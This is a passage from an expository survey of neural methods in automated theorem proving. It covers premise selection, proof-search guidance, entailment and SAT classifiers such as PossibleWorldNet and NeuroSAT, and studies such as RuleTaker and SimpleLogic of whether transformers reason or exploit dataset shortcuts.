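Naive Bayes, one of the usual learners, scores a fact by multiplying how often earlier proofs used it by how often each of the goal's symbols appeared in the theorems proved with it. It treats the symbols as independent. Nearest neighbors, the other common method, finds earlier theorems that resemble the goal and favors the facts used in their proofs. A simple version weights each neighbor by the number of symbols it shares with the goal, then divides that weight equally among the facts used in its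 proof.

For the goal A ∩ B ⊆ A, suppose there are three earlier proofs:

- (A ∩ B) ∩ C ⊆ B, from the subset rule and the intersection rule
- A ⊆ A ∪ B, from the subset rule and a rule for unions
- (A ∩ B) ∩ C = (A ∩ C) ∩ B, from commutativity and associativity

The first theorem shares two symbols with the goal, so each of its two facts gets 1. The others share one symbol each, so their facts get 1/2. The subset rule's total is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Naive Bayes gives the subset rule a score of 2/3 × 1 × 1/2 ≈ 0.33, because two of the three proofs used it, and of those two theorems, both contained ⊆ and one contained ∩.

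| Fact | MePo, plain | MePo, rarity-weighted, first round | Nearest neighbors | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset rule (useful) | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Intersection rule (useful) | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Commutativity (not needed) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both learners rank the useful facts first without using any logic, only a record that theorems about ⊆ tend to need the subset rule. Real versions also give rare symbols more weight, and replace the zero in the last column with a small number so that one missing combination can't rule out a fact.

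In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) tested learned fact selection on the library behind the computer-checked proof of Kepler's sphere-packing conjecture. Their system proved 39% of 14,185 theorems without human help, using only the theorems and proofs that came before each one. In *Stronger Automation for Flyspeck by Feature Weighting and Strategy Evolution*, they raised this to 45.5%, mainly by giving better weights to the features that their nearest-neighbor method compares.

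MaSh added such learning to Isabelle, where it ran in the background as people worked. *MaSh*, the first paper on the tool, cites comparisons in which learned selectors beat symbol-based ones on Mizar and Flyspeck. Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues report in *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL* that MaSh also outperformed the old selector on large Isabelle projects.

### DeepMath

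All these methods compare features that people chose, such as symbols and subterms. In *DeepMath* (2016), Alemi, Chollet and colleagues instead trained neural networks on the text of the formulas. Li and colleagues count *DeepMath* among the seminal works that treated premise selection as yes-or-no classification by neural networks.

The data came from 57,917 Mizar theorems, translated into first-order logic. Alemi and colleagues used only the 32,524 theorems for which provers had already found proofs. They held out a random 10% of these, some to monitor training and 2,742 for the final test. The formulas are hard for a network to handle because they range from 5 to 84,299 characters, and 60.3% of the distinct words occur fewer than ten times.

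One network converts the conjecture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for a candidate fact. A classifier takes both embeddings and outputs the probability that the fact is useful for the conjecture. Training minimizes the log loss, counting a fact as useful if the known proof used it. Because a fact's embedding does not depend on the conjecture, the system can compute it once and store it. To rank a library for a new conjecture, the system then only has to embed the conjecture and run the small classifier once per fact.

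The character-level model reads up to 2,048 characters of a formula. Its convolutional layers detect short patterns of neighboring characters, and a final step keeps the strongest response to each pattern, wherever it occurred. This model can't determine what a rare symbol means. The definition-level model therefore replaces each symbol with the character-level embedding, a list of numbers, of the statement that defines it. A symbol that occurs only twice in the library is then represented by information from its definition, instead of by numbers learned from those two occurrences.

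The choice of unused facts for training also mattered. Most facts in a library are obviously irrelevant to a given conjecture, so a network learns little from rejecting them. During training, a second process looked for unused facts that the network scored above at least one used fact. These made up about a quarter of the examples, and including them doubled the number of test theorems that E could prove from the top 16 facts.

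For the final test, E tried each theorem with the top 16 facts, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024. Unlike a comparison with the labels, this test allows for proofs that differ from the known one.

| Ranking method | Proved from the top 16 | Proved with any number up to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 24.6% | 65.1% |
| Characters | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| Words, without definitions | 25.9% | 64.0% |
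| Definitions | 26.8% | 66.4% |
| Definitions and characters, averaged | 30.5% | 67.9% |

The definition-level model proved 1,822 theorems, slightly more than the 1,786 that nearest neighbors proved. Together the two methods proved 74.25% of the test set, so the model must have proved about 250 theorems that nearest neighbors missed, and nearest neighbors about 214 that the model missed. If a coin toss had decided which method proved each of these 464 theorems, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

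The stronger result is that the network selected different facts than nearest neighbors did. Adding nearest neighbors to the definition-level model raised that model's total to 74.25%, while adding the character-level model raised it only to 69.8%, although both additions gave E the same number of extra attempts. All the methods together proved 80.9%. Two of the models also helped E prove 823 Mizar statements that no prover had proved before.

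These percentages cover only the theorems in the library that some prover had already proved. Because the training and test sets were split at random, the training data could include proofs written after a test theorem, and some of those proofs may have used it. The nearest-neighbor baseline had the same advantage, and in earlier experiments this had made little difference to its results.

*Premise selection with neural networks and distributed representation of features* (Kucik and Korovin, 2018) trained a small network on the same data using only the number of times each function or predicate symbol occurs. This leaves out variables, quantifiers, connectives and word order, so "P implies Q" and "Q implies P" have the same input. The network still classified 76.45% of pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. But Kucik and Korovin split the data by pairs, so most test conjectures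 also appeared in training with other facts. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) used a stricter split of the same data that kept test conjectures out of training.

### Why "unused" is a noisy label

If a library contains two equivalent lemmas and the recorded proof uses one, the other counts as a negative example, even though it would have worked just as well. Kucik and Korovin point out that a proof shows which facts were useful, but nothing comparable shows that a fact is useless.

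Choosing different negatives doesn't solve the problem. Facts from an unrelated area of mathematics are almost certainly useless, but a network can reject them by topic alone. The negatives in the Mizar data were facts that a nearest-neighbor method ranked highly but the proof did not use. Training on them teaches a network finer distinctions, but they are also the most likely to be useful in some other proof. Kucik and Korovin saw no good solution to this. Alemi and colleagues proved more theorems when they used difficult negatives, which suggests that the finer distinctions were worth some wrong labels.

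Noisy labels also distort the scores. If half the examples are labeled "unused" and a tenth of those would help in some other proof, a perfect predictor of usefulness would match only 95% of the labels. Training on such labels teaches a network to predict what the recorded proof used. If half the recorded proofs use one of two equivalent lemmas and half use the other, the log loss is lowest when the network gives each a probability of 0.5, although either would always work.

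### HolStep and the missing conjecture

In *HolStep*, Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017) released a much larger dataset, with about 2.2 million examples from roughly 11,400 proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light. Each example is an intermediate statement derived during work on a proof. Half of these statements were needed for the final proof. Kaliszyk and colleagues trained each type of model twice, once on the statement alone and once on the statement with the conjecture.

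The best networks scored 83% whether or not they were given the conjecture. Logistic regression, which here only used which symbols or characters occur, scored 71% in both cases. A step's usefulness should depend on what is being proved, so a network that had learned relevance should score higher with the conjecture. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that their models were matching short patterns of characters or symbols and doing no logical reasoning.

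In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) offer another explanation, that a model can gain little from using the conjecture on this dataset. Only 0.8% of the training statements are useful for one conjecture and unused for another. Without the conjecture, the highest possible accuracy is 97%. Their own network, FormulaNet, reached 90.3% with the conjecture and 90.0% without it. Their explanation is supported by the fact that even this much better network gained almost nothing from the conjecture.

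How the examples were generated may explain what the networks learned instead. All the statements come from work on the conjecture in question, so even the unused ones are on topic. Many of the unused steps are by-products of automated procedures, such as attempts to meet the conditions for applying a rewrite rule. The unused steps are also shorter, averaging 460 characters against 536 for the used steps. A network could therefore score well by recognizing by-products. It would be relying on a pattern in the dataset, but that pattern could still help a prover that generates similar by-products.

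### FormulaNet's graphs

FormulaNet's main idea was to remove information that has no logical meaning, such as the names of variables. "For every x there is a y with Q(x, y)" means the same if u and v replace x and y, but it becomes a different string. Wang and colleagues first turned a formula into a tree, with each function or quantifier above the parts it applies to. They then connected each quantifier to every occurrence of its variable, merged those occurrences into a single node and replaced the variable's name with a generic label, since the connections still show which variable is which.

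Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its label. In each update, the network combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbors, so after three updates they reflect all nodes up to three connections away. The update also includes terms for the order of arguments, because f(x, y) and f(y, x) generally differ. The network then takes the largest value in each position across all nodes, and a classifier uses the resulting list to predict whether the statement is useful.

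To find out whether variable names mattered, Wang and colleagues trained four versions of a simpler network that ignores argument order, and tested them before and after shuffling the names.

| Input | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with variable names | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Tree without variable names | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Graph with variable names | 89.8% | 83.5% |
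| Graph without variable names | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Networks that were given the names relied on them, and lost more than six percentage points of accuracy when the names changed but the meaning did not. The names were a clear case of a shortcut, a surface feature that correlates with the correct answer without determining it. The graph without names kept its full accuracy because its encoding left them out, not because the network had learned to ignore them. With no updates, when the network has only an unordered collection of labels, accuracy was still 81.5%. Most of the performance therefore came from which constants and functions a statement mentions, and structure added about nine points.

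### Guiding the search itself

Premise selection happens once, before the search. Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, used networks inside the prover E to choose the next clause to process, a decision that a prover makes thousands of times. Their network takes the negated conjecture and a clause, and estimates the probability that the final proof will use the clause. They trained it on proofs of Mizar theorems and excluded every proof of a held-out theorem from the training set.

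On a test set with equal numbers of used and unused clauses, the best network classified 81.5% correctly. A real search has far more unused clauses than used ones. If one clause in 100 were useful and the network classified about 81.5% of each kind correctly, only about 4% of the clauses it marked as useful would actually be useful. The network was also slow, since E could perform hundreds or thousands of steps in the time it took to score one clause. The network guided E poorly on its own. Loos and colleagues got their best results by alternating between selecting clauses with the network and with E's usual rules for 20 minutes, then using only the usual rules for another 10.

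The main test used 25,361 Mizar theorems that had human proofs but no automated ones. Loos and colleagues proved 1,866 of them, or 7.36%, which raised the share of Mizar theorems with automated proofs from 56% to 59%. Guidance was responsible for only part of this result, because the total includes unguided runs and the premise selection came from character-level networks like those of Alemi and colleagues. In one comparison without guidance, premise selection raised the number of proofs from 145 to 458. With two such selectors, E's usual rules proved 674 theorems and the best guided version proved 1,101.

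That best version used a simple convolutional network that classified 80.3% of the balanced test clauses correctly. A more accurate network, which classified 81.5% correctly, helped E prove only 997 theorems. Loos and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, because the more accurate network took longer to score each clause and E ran out of time.

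## Networks trained to label formulas true or false, 2018 to 2019

Premise selectors learn from noisy labels, but in propositional logic the labels can be computed exactly. Propositional formulas combine variables such as p and q, each either true or false, using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). A formula A entails a formula B if every assignment of truth values that makes A true also makes B true. For n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, one per row of a truth table, so when n is small a program can check them all to decide whether A entails B. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (Evans, Saxton and colleagues, 2018) tested which kinds of network can predict entailment from the formulas alone.

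### Four formulas at a time

The simplest way to build a dataset is to collect random pairs for which the entailment holds and an equal number for which it fails. Evans and colleagues found that in such pairs, properties of A alone help predict the label. A was true under 3.7 assignments on average in the positive pairs and 10.3 in the negative ones, because an entailment is less likely to fail when A is rarely true. The outermost connective of A was ∧ in 35% of the positive pairs and 20% of the negative ones. A network could use these differences to score above 50% without comparing the two formulas.

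Evans and colleagues therefore generated formulas in groups of four, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂, such that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. Their example uses p and q:

| | B₁: p ∨ q | B₂: ¬q |
|---|---|---|
| A₁: p | entails | does not entail |
| A₂: ¬p ∧ ¬q | does not entail | entails |

The formula p does not entail ¬q, because both variables could be true, and ¬p ∧ ¬q does not entail p ∨ q, because it makes p ∨ q false. Each formula appears in one positive pair, where A entails B, and one negative pair, where it does not. A classifier that reads only A must give the same answer for both pairs that contain it, so it gets exactly one right. The same is true of a classifier that reads only B. One clue remains for a classifier that reads both formulas, because B has an average of 1.25 variables that are missing from A in positive pairs and 1.60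 in negative pairs.

Evans and colleagues also removed test formulas that differed from training formulas only in their variable names. For example, if the training data included the question of whether p entails ¬q ∧ p, the test data could not include the question of whether r entails ¬s ∧ r. In some training runs they randomly shuffled the variable names in each example, which raised the accuracy of the networks that follow a formula's tree structure by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without the shuffling, these networks had evidently not learned that a variable's name is arbitrary.

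### Accuracy on larger formulas

The training set had 100,000 pairs with at most ten variables each. There were five test sets:

| Test set | Pairs | Mean variables | Mean connectives | Mean truth-table rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 81 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 5.8 | 17.4 | 184 |
| Big | 5,000 | 8.0 | 20.9 | 3,311 |
| Massive | 2,230 | 18.4 | 49.4 | 848,570 |
| Exam | 100 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |

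The exam set came from logic textbooks. For this set and the massive one, Evans and colleagues took true entailments and altered B until the entailment failed, instead of using groups of four. B alone might therefore contain clues to whether the entailment holds. But the networks trained only on groups of four, so they had no chance to learn what an altered formula looks like.

Evans and colleagues compared mostly standard architectures, along with their own design, PossibleWorldNet. Two baselines average the vectors of a formula's symbols and so ignore their order. The convolutional network resembles those in *DeepMath*. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, and a two-way version also reads backward. Some LSTMs read A and B separately, and others read them as one sequence. Tree networks combine the vectors of a formula's parts in the order set by its brackets. The table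 gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing scores 50%.

| Network | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol average, linear | 51.4 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Symbol average, several layers | 57.1 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 56.0 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Convolutional | 59.7 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| LSTM, separate | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
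| Two-way LSTM, separate | 65.8 | 58.2 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 78.0 |
| LSTM, one sequence | 61.8 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 61.0 |
| Two-way LSTM, one sequence | 64.0 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 50.5 | 66.0 |
| Tree network | 72.2 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 85.0 |
| Tree LSTM | 77.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 75.0 |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |

The networks that read formulas as plain sequences got much of their accuracy from short formulas, and on the massive set they did little better than guessing. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, did no better than averaging symbols. Researchers later trained transformers on logic that scored far higher, sometimes by using shortcuts. Tree networks did well on the hard and big sets but lost most of their advantage on the massive one. The exam scores are less informative because that set has only 100 examples, so an accuracy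 of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points.

### PossibleWorldNet

PossibleWorldNet follows the definition of entailment. A formula A entails a formula B if B is true in every "world", or assignment of truth values, where A is true. If A(w) and B(w) are 1 when the formula is true in world w and 0 when it is false, this means that A(w) ≤ B(w) in every world. Evans and colleagues write this condition as a product with one factor per world, which is 1 if the inequality holds in that world and 0 if it doesn't. For example, p does not entail ¬q, because the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0 in the world where both variables are true. That world's factor is 0, so the product is 0 even though the other three factors are 1.

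A network can't learn from this formula directly, because a small change in its weights wouldn't change a factor of 0 or 1. Evans and colleagues replaced each part with a continuous version:

- A world is a vector of random numbers instead of a list of truth values.
- Each variable has its own learned matrix, which multiplies the world vector. Training can therefore make p depend on one aspect of the random numbers and q on another.
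- Each connective has a learned matrix that combines the vectors of its parts, following the formula's tree, until there is one vector for A and one for B.
- A learned function takes these two vectors and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which replaces the test of whether A(w) ≤ B(w).

The network repeats this in up to 256 worlds with the same weights and multiplies the results. If every factor were 0.99, the product over 256 worlds would be only 0.08. For the product to exceed 0.5, the factors must average above about 0.997, so the network has to evaluate formulas almost without error in each world to recognize true entailments. Evans and colleagues found that the error rate fell steadily as they added worlds, even though this added no weights.

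### Random testing as a rival explanation

A short program with no learning could do something similar. To test whether A entails B, it would pick random truth assignments and answer "no" if any of them makes A true and B false, and "yes" otherwise. It would never reject a true entailment. If a fraction f of the truth-table rows refutes a false entailment, the program would wrongly accept it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ after checking k random rows.

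| Question | Rows that refute it | Found by 32 tests | Found by 256 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does p entail ¬q? | 1 of 4 | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Does p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₅ entail ¬p₆? | 1 of 64 | 40% | 98% |
| Does p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₉ entail ¬p₁₀? | 1 of 1,024 | 3% | 22% |
| Does p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₁₉ entail ¬p₂₀? | 1 of 1,048,576 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

Random testing detects nearly all false entailments when truth tables are small or counterexamples are common, but it rarely detects one that has a single counterexample among a million rows.

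Evans and colleagues estimated that testing random rows of the truth table on the hard set had a 75.9% chance of finding a counterexample with 32 rows, 86.5% with 64, 93.4% with 128 and 97.2% with 256. PossibleWorldNet's accuracy on that set was 96.7% in their table and 97.3% in their text. If the 97.2% covers only false entailments, random testing with 256 rows gets 98.6% of the whole set right, because it makes no mistakes on the true half. Random testing, which takes only a few lines of code, was thus about as accurate as the network or slightly better. Evans and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat the random vectors as truth assignments.

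The result on the massive set fits this explanation. If PossibleWorldNet accepted every true entailment there, as random testing would, its 73.4% accuracy means it caught about 47% of the false ones. Chvalovský (2019), in *Top-Down Neural Model for Formulae*, also judged PossibleWorldNet's performance to be similar to that of testing random truth values.

PossibleWorldNet's designers supplied each formula's tree, the instruction to evaluate it in many worlds, and the rule that a single failure is decisive. From the labels alone, the network learned to extract something like truth values from random numbers, and learned how the four connectives act on them. That is an achievement, but the connectives' truth tables have only 14 rows in total. The ordinary tree network, which had the trees but not the worlds, scored 27 points lower on the hard set, so most of the success came from the built-in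 procedure. Evans and colleagues said the result was to be expected, since this network had the strongest built-in assumptions. They also pointed out that those assumptions are not specific to propositional logic, and speculated that the design would work for other logics.

Random testing is even more effective on equations. Arabshahi, Singh and Anandkumar (2018), in *Combining Symbolic Expressions and Black-box Function Evaluations in Neural Programs*, trained networks to label equations from algebra and trigonometry as true or false. Their 17,632 equations came from about 140 known identities. They made true equations by replacing parts of an identity with equal expressions, such as x + y with y + x, and false ones by changing symbols at random. Their best network, a tree LSTM that also trained on numerical values of the functions, labeled 97.2% of held-out equations correctly. After training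 only on equations up to three levels deep, it still scored 96.2% on equations four levels deep. Sympy, a program for symbolic algebra, scored 81.7%, but Arabshahi and colleagues counted every equation it left undecided as an error.

Davis (2021), in *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification*, argued that these scores show almost nothing about symbolic reasoning. The true and false equations look different because they came from different procedures. An equation containing sin(sin(x)) is almost certainly false, since random changes can produce that expression but the substitutions probably can't. The method for making true equations also can't derive simple ones such as 2 + π = π + 2. A network could use such patterns on deeper equations too, so the test on four levels doesn't rule out that it relied on them.

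Davis also gave a method that needs no learning, which is to calculate both sides at random values of the variables. At x = 1.6, sin²(sin x) + cos²(sin x) equals 1, as it should. If the second exponent is changed to 3, the result is 0.8657, so the equation is false. Davis guessed that the method would be right 99.9999% of the time on such equations. It can fail because of rounding errors or near misses, such as Davis's example of 22π⁴, which differs from 2,143 by only about 0.000003.

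Evaluating both sides of an equation at one random point usually shows whether it is true, because different smooth functions typically disagree almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree at most d provably agree at a random point with probability at most d/N, where N is the number of values each variable can take. With degree 4 and a million values, that is at most four in a million. Checking 256 random rows of a truth table may not show whether an entailment holds, because two propositional formulas can agree on every row except one. Laws about magmas can be tested on small magmas instead of random points.

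Davis thought it unlikely that the networks had discovered this method, but admitted it would be hard to be sure. The criticism is mainly of the benchmark, because a high score on a task that a few lines of code can solve is weak evidence that a network has learned to reason.

### Networks that ignore names

PossibleWorldNet has separate weights for each of 26 letters, but Chvalovský's network ignores the letters and records only which occurrences belong to the same variable. It works from the whole formula down to its variables, like a person looking for a contradiction. For example, if (p → q) ∨ (q → p) is false, then both implications are false. The first is false only if p is true and q is false, and the second only if q is true and p is false. These can't both hold, so the formula is always true. Chvalovský applied the network to entailment by using the fact that A entails B exactly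 when A → B is always true.

The network starts with a vector for the whole formula. At each connective, a small network turns the incoming vector into one vector for each part, until every occurrence of a variable has its own vector. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs in sequence, then combines the vectors that belong to the same variable. A second recurrent network combines the results for all the variables into a prediction. Chvalovský's experiments suggested that the first recurrent network checks for conflicting requirements on a variable, but did not establish how the whole network handles large formulas.

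Rawson and Reger (2019), in *Directed Graph Networks for Logical Entailment*, turned each formula into a graph. They merged repeated parts, represented variables as unnamed nodes, and passed information up and down the graph through 48 layers. A version that did not distinguish the two directions did little better than chance.

| Network | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
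| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |
| Chvalovský | 95.9 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 96.0 |
| Rawson and Reger | 99.3 | 91.2 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 97.0 |

PossibleWorldNet's accuracy fell 20 points between the big and massive sets, while the other two networks' did not fall. Random testing gets weaker as truth tables grow, so it is a poor explanation for those two networks' steady scores. Chvalovský considered whether his network was exploiting an unnoticed regularity in the dataset. After training on two other collections of formulas, it judged equivalence on unseen groups of formulas with 98.3% and 80.5% accuracy, which is evidence that such a regularity doesn't fully explain its results. The steady scores don't prove that size makes no difference, because altering a long formula at random may produce errors that are easier to spot than those in the groups of four.

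Names are a bigger problem in first-order logic, which also has symbols for functions and relations. Provers create new symbols when they convert formulas to clauses, and these made up almost 40% of the symbols in the Mizar data that Alemi and colleagues had used. FormulaNet removed the names of variables but still needed those of functions and relations. In *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban removed these too. Each symbol is a node linked to every place where it occurs, so the network must infer its role from how it appears in the formulas. Renaming symbols or reordering clauses can't affect the output. Neither can replacing a relation P with ¬P everywhere, because the network represents ¬P by negating the vector for P.

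This network distinguished useful facts from unused ones with about 80% accuracy. It also helped the prover leanCoP solve 1,322 held-out problems after one round of training, compared with 908 for an earlier system that used decision trees. Olšák and colleagues then trained it to predict the erased names, and it got 65% right. For one theorem about sets, it assigned a probability of about 0.2 to swapping union and intersection, which yields another true theorem. Much of a symbol's meaning can therefore be recovered from structure alone, but structure can't always distinguish two notions whose laws remain true when the notions are swapped.

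### NeuroSAT

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true. A entails B exactly when A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, so a satisfiability classifier can also predict entailment. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained such a classifier, NeuroSAT, in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). Its training formulas were made of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or".

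Selsam and colleagues generated the training problems in pairs that differ in a single literal. A program adds random clauses until the problem becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause. For example, x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y force y to be true, and ¬y ∨ z then forces z to be true. Adding ¬y ∨ ¬z makes the problem unsatisfiable. If the last clause is y ∨ ¬z instead, setting y and z to true satisfies all four clauses. Negating a literal always makes the problem satisfiable, because any solution to the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, so negating one of them makes that clause true. With 40 variables, a problem has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, so counting symbols is nearly useless. Selsam and colleagues could not get an LSTM above 50% accuracy even on its own training data.

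NeuroSAT represents each literal and each clause by 128 numbers. In each iteration, it updates each clause using the sum of messages from its literals. It then updates each literal using the sum of messages from the clauses that contain it and the numbers for its negation. After 26 iterations, it gives each literal a score and averages the scores to predict whether the problem is satisfiable. The only training signal is one bit per problem, which gives the correct answer.

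On new problems with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time. It recognized 96% of the unsatisfiable problems and 73% of the satisfiable ones. At first it predicted "unsatisfiable" with low confidence on every problem. On the satisfiable problems it got right, the scores then suddenly switched to "satisfiable" with high confidence. When this happened, the literals' numbers formed two clusters, one for the literals that are true in a solution and one for those that are false. Treating one cluster as true and the other as false, and trying both options, gave a correct solution for 70% of all the satisfiable problems.

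NeuroSAT had therefore learned to search for solutions, although its training included none. Its "satisfiable" predictions are more trustworthy than its "unsatisfiable" ones, because a program can usually extract an assignment and check it. An "unsatisfiable" prediction means only that the network has not yet found a solution. NeuroSAT could therefore produce a counterexample to an entailment, but not a proof of one.

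NeuroSAT solved more problems when it ran longer. On problems with 200 variables, five times the training maximum, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable cases in 26 iterations and 25% in four times as many. These problems have 2¹⁶⁰ times as many assignments as the largest training problems, so testing random assignments can't explain the successes. Selsam and colleagues also translated 4,888 solvable puzzles about small graphs, such as coloring them with a few colors, into clauses. NeuroSAT solved 85% of these within 512 iterations. Survey propagation, a well-known algorithm that passes messages in a similar way but involves no learning, solved none on its own.

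Selsam and colleagues also trained a second copy of the same architecture on problems in which every unsatisfiable case contained one of three small contradictions, one of which puts two pigeons in a hole with room for one. This copy reached 100% accuracy on new problems of the same kind, apparently by memorizing the three patterns. They saw no evidence that it could recognize any other contradiction, so its perfect score was a weaker sign of reasoning than NeuroSAT's 85%.

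*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of what such networks compute. The vectors behave like truth values that can vary continuously, and each iteration adjusts them so that more clauses hold. This resembles a known way of approximating MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, and explains why extra iterations help. The networks still can't compete with ordinary solvers.

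NeuroSAT's designers built in the graph, the repeated updates and the equal treatment of all variables, but no rule for finding solutions. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) cites NeuroSAT's success on larger formulas as evidence that networks with the right structure can partly learn general logical operations.

Because NeuroSAT treats all literals equally, it cannot distinguish some satisfiable problems from unsatisfiable ones. For example, the conditions x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃ hold when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false, but changing the last one to x₂ = x₃ makes them contradictory. Written as clauses, both versions have two literals in every clause and two clauses for every literal. NeuroSAT starts with the same numbers for every literal, so all literals receive identical messages in every iteration, and it must give both problems the same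 answer. Peltonen and Wattenhofer give this example in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026). They also prove that, for every fixed k, stronger networks that compare groups of k nodes at once fail on some such pairs. They found that random formulas are usually irregular enough for a network to distinguish the literals. Formulas from solver competitions, including industrial ones, often needed more iterations, and for some of them no number of iterations was enough to predict a solution.

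## Whether transformers reason or exploit statistical shortcuts, 2020 to 2026

In 2018, Evans and colleagues trained a transformer on propositional formulas, but it did little better than guessing. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) reported one that correctly answered 99% of a different set of logic questions. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such scores, because a network could reach them by applying the rules of logic or by exploiting patterns that usually go with the right answer.

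### RuleTaker

The dataset, RuleTaker, contains problems written in simple English. Each has up to 16 facts, up to nine rules and a statement to label true or false. In one example, the facts include "Bob is big", and the rules include "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". "Bob is green" is therefore true, with a proof depth of 2 because the proof applies two rules in a row. A statement that the facts and rules don't prove, such as "Dave is blue" in the same example, counts as false.

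Clark and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The model takes the facts, rules and statement together as input and outputs a single score, without writing any steps. They trained five copies, each on problems up to a different proof depth, and tested each copy on depths 0 to 5. No set of facts and rules appeared in both the training and test data, so answers couldn't leak from one to the other, as they can with implications about magmas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

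| Proof depth in the test | Trained on depth 0 | Trained up to 1 | Trained up to 2 | Trained up to 3 | Trained up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The copy trained up to depth 3 did almost as well on depth 5, which is the best evidence in the paper that it had learned a general procedure. The copy trained on depth 0 did much worse than guessing on deep problems because it had learned to answer "false" unless the statement was among the facts, and most of the deep statements were true.

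Deleting sentences from the premises was a more direct test. If every proof of a true statement needs the deleted sentence, the answer should change to "false". The network trained up to depth 5 made this change only 81% of the time and otherwise still called the unprovable statement true. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the network kept its answer more than 99% of the time.

Knowledge of English also contributed to the scores. When Clark and colleagues consistently replaced every word with a random one, which made the sentences ungrammatical, accuracy after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. On a set of rules about electrical circuits, the network trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while the one trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors involved a kind of question that was very rare in the training data.

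Clark and colleagues claimed only that transformers can reproduce the answers of a formal reasoner, and left open whether this is reasoning. They suggested training a network on problems that a prover can solve, applying it to problems that require too much computation for the prover, and then using a formal reasoner to verify the conclusions the network rates as likely.

### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied an even simpler class of problems, SimpleLogic. Every fact is about Alice, such as "Alice is tender", and every rule has one to three conditions, such as "If dull and mean, then elegant". A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, which have no meaning beyond what the rules give them, and needs a proof depth of at most 6. Forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every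 rule whose conditions it has established, and repeats until nothing new appears. The statement in question is true if it is among the results.

BERT, a 12-layer transformer similar to RoBERTa, is large enough to run this algorithm. Zhang and colleagues showed this by choosing its weights by hand:

- The first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers, with a code and a truth value for each adjective.
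- In each later layer, every condition looks for a rule or fact that concludes the same adjective and copies its truth value. A condition that has been established gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other gets a value between 0 and 0.2.
- The layer adds up the values of a rule's three conditions, filling any empty places with conditions that are always true. Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, while two true and one false add up to at most 2.2. The layer marks the conclusion as true only if the sum reaches 2.4.

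Each layer after the first performs one round of forward chaining, and the network solves every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails on these problems, the cause can't be a lack of capacity.

If every possible problem were equally likely, more than 99.99% would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two other ways. The rule-first method picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then computes the answer. The label-first method randomly labels each adjective true or false, then picks facts and rules that agree with those labels. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. They made 560,000 examples with each method, with the same number for every depth, and trained BERT on them.

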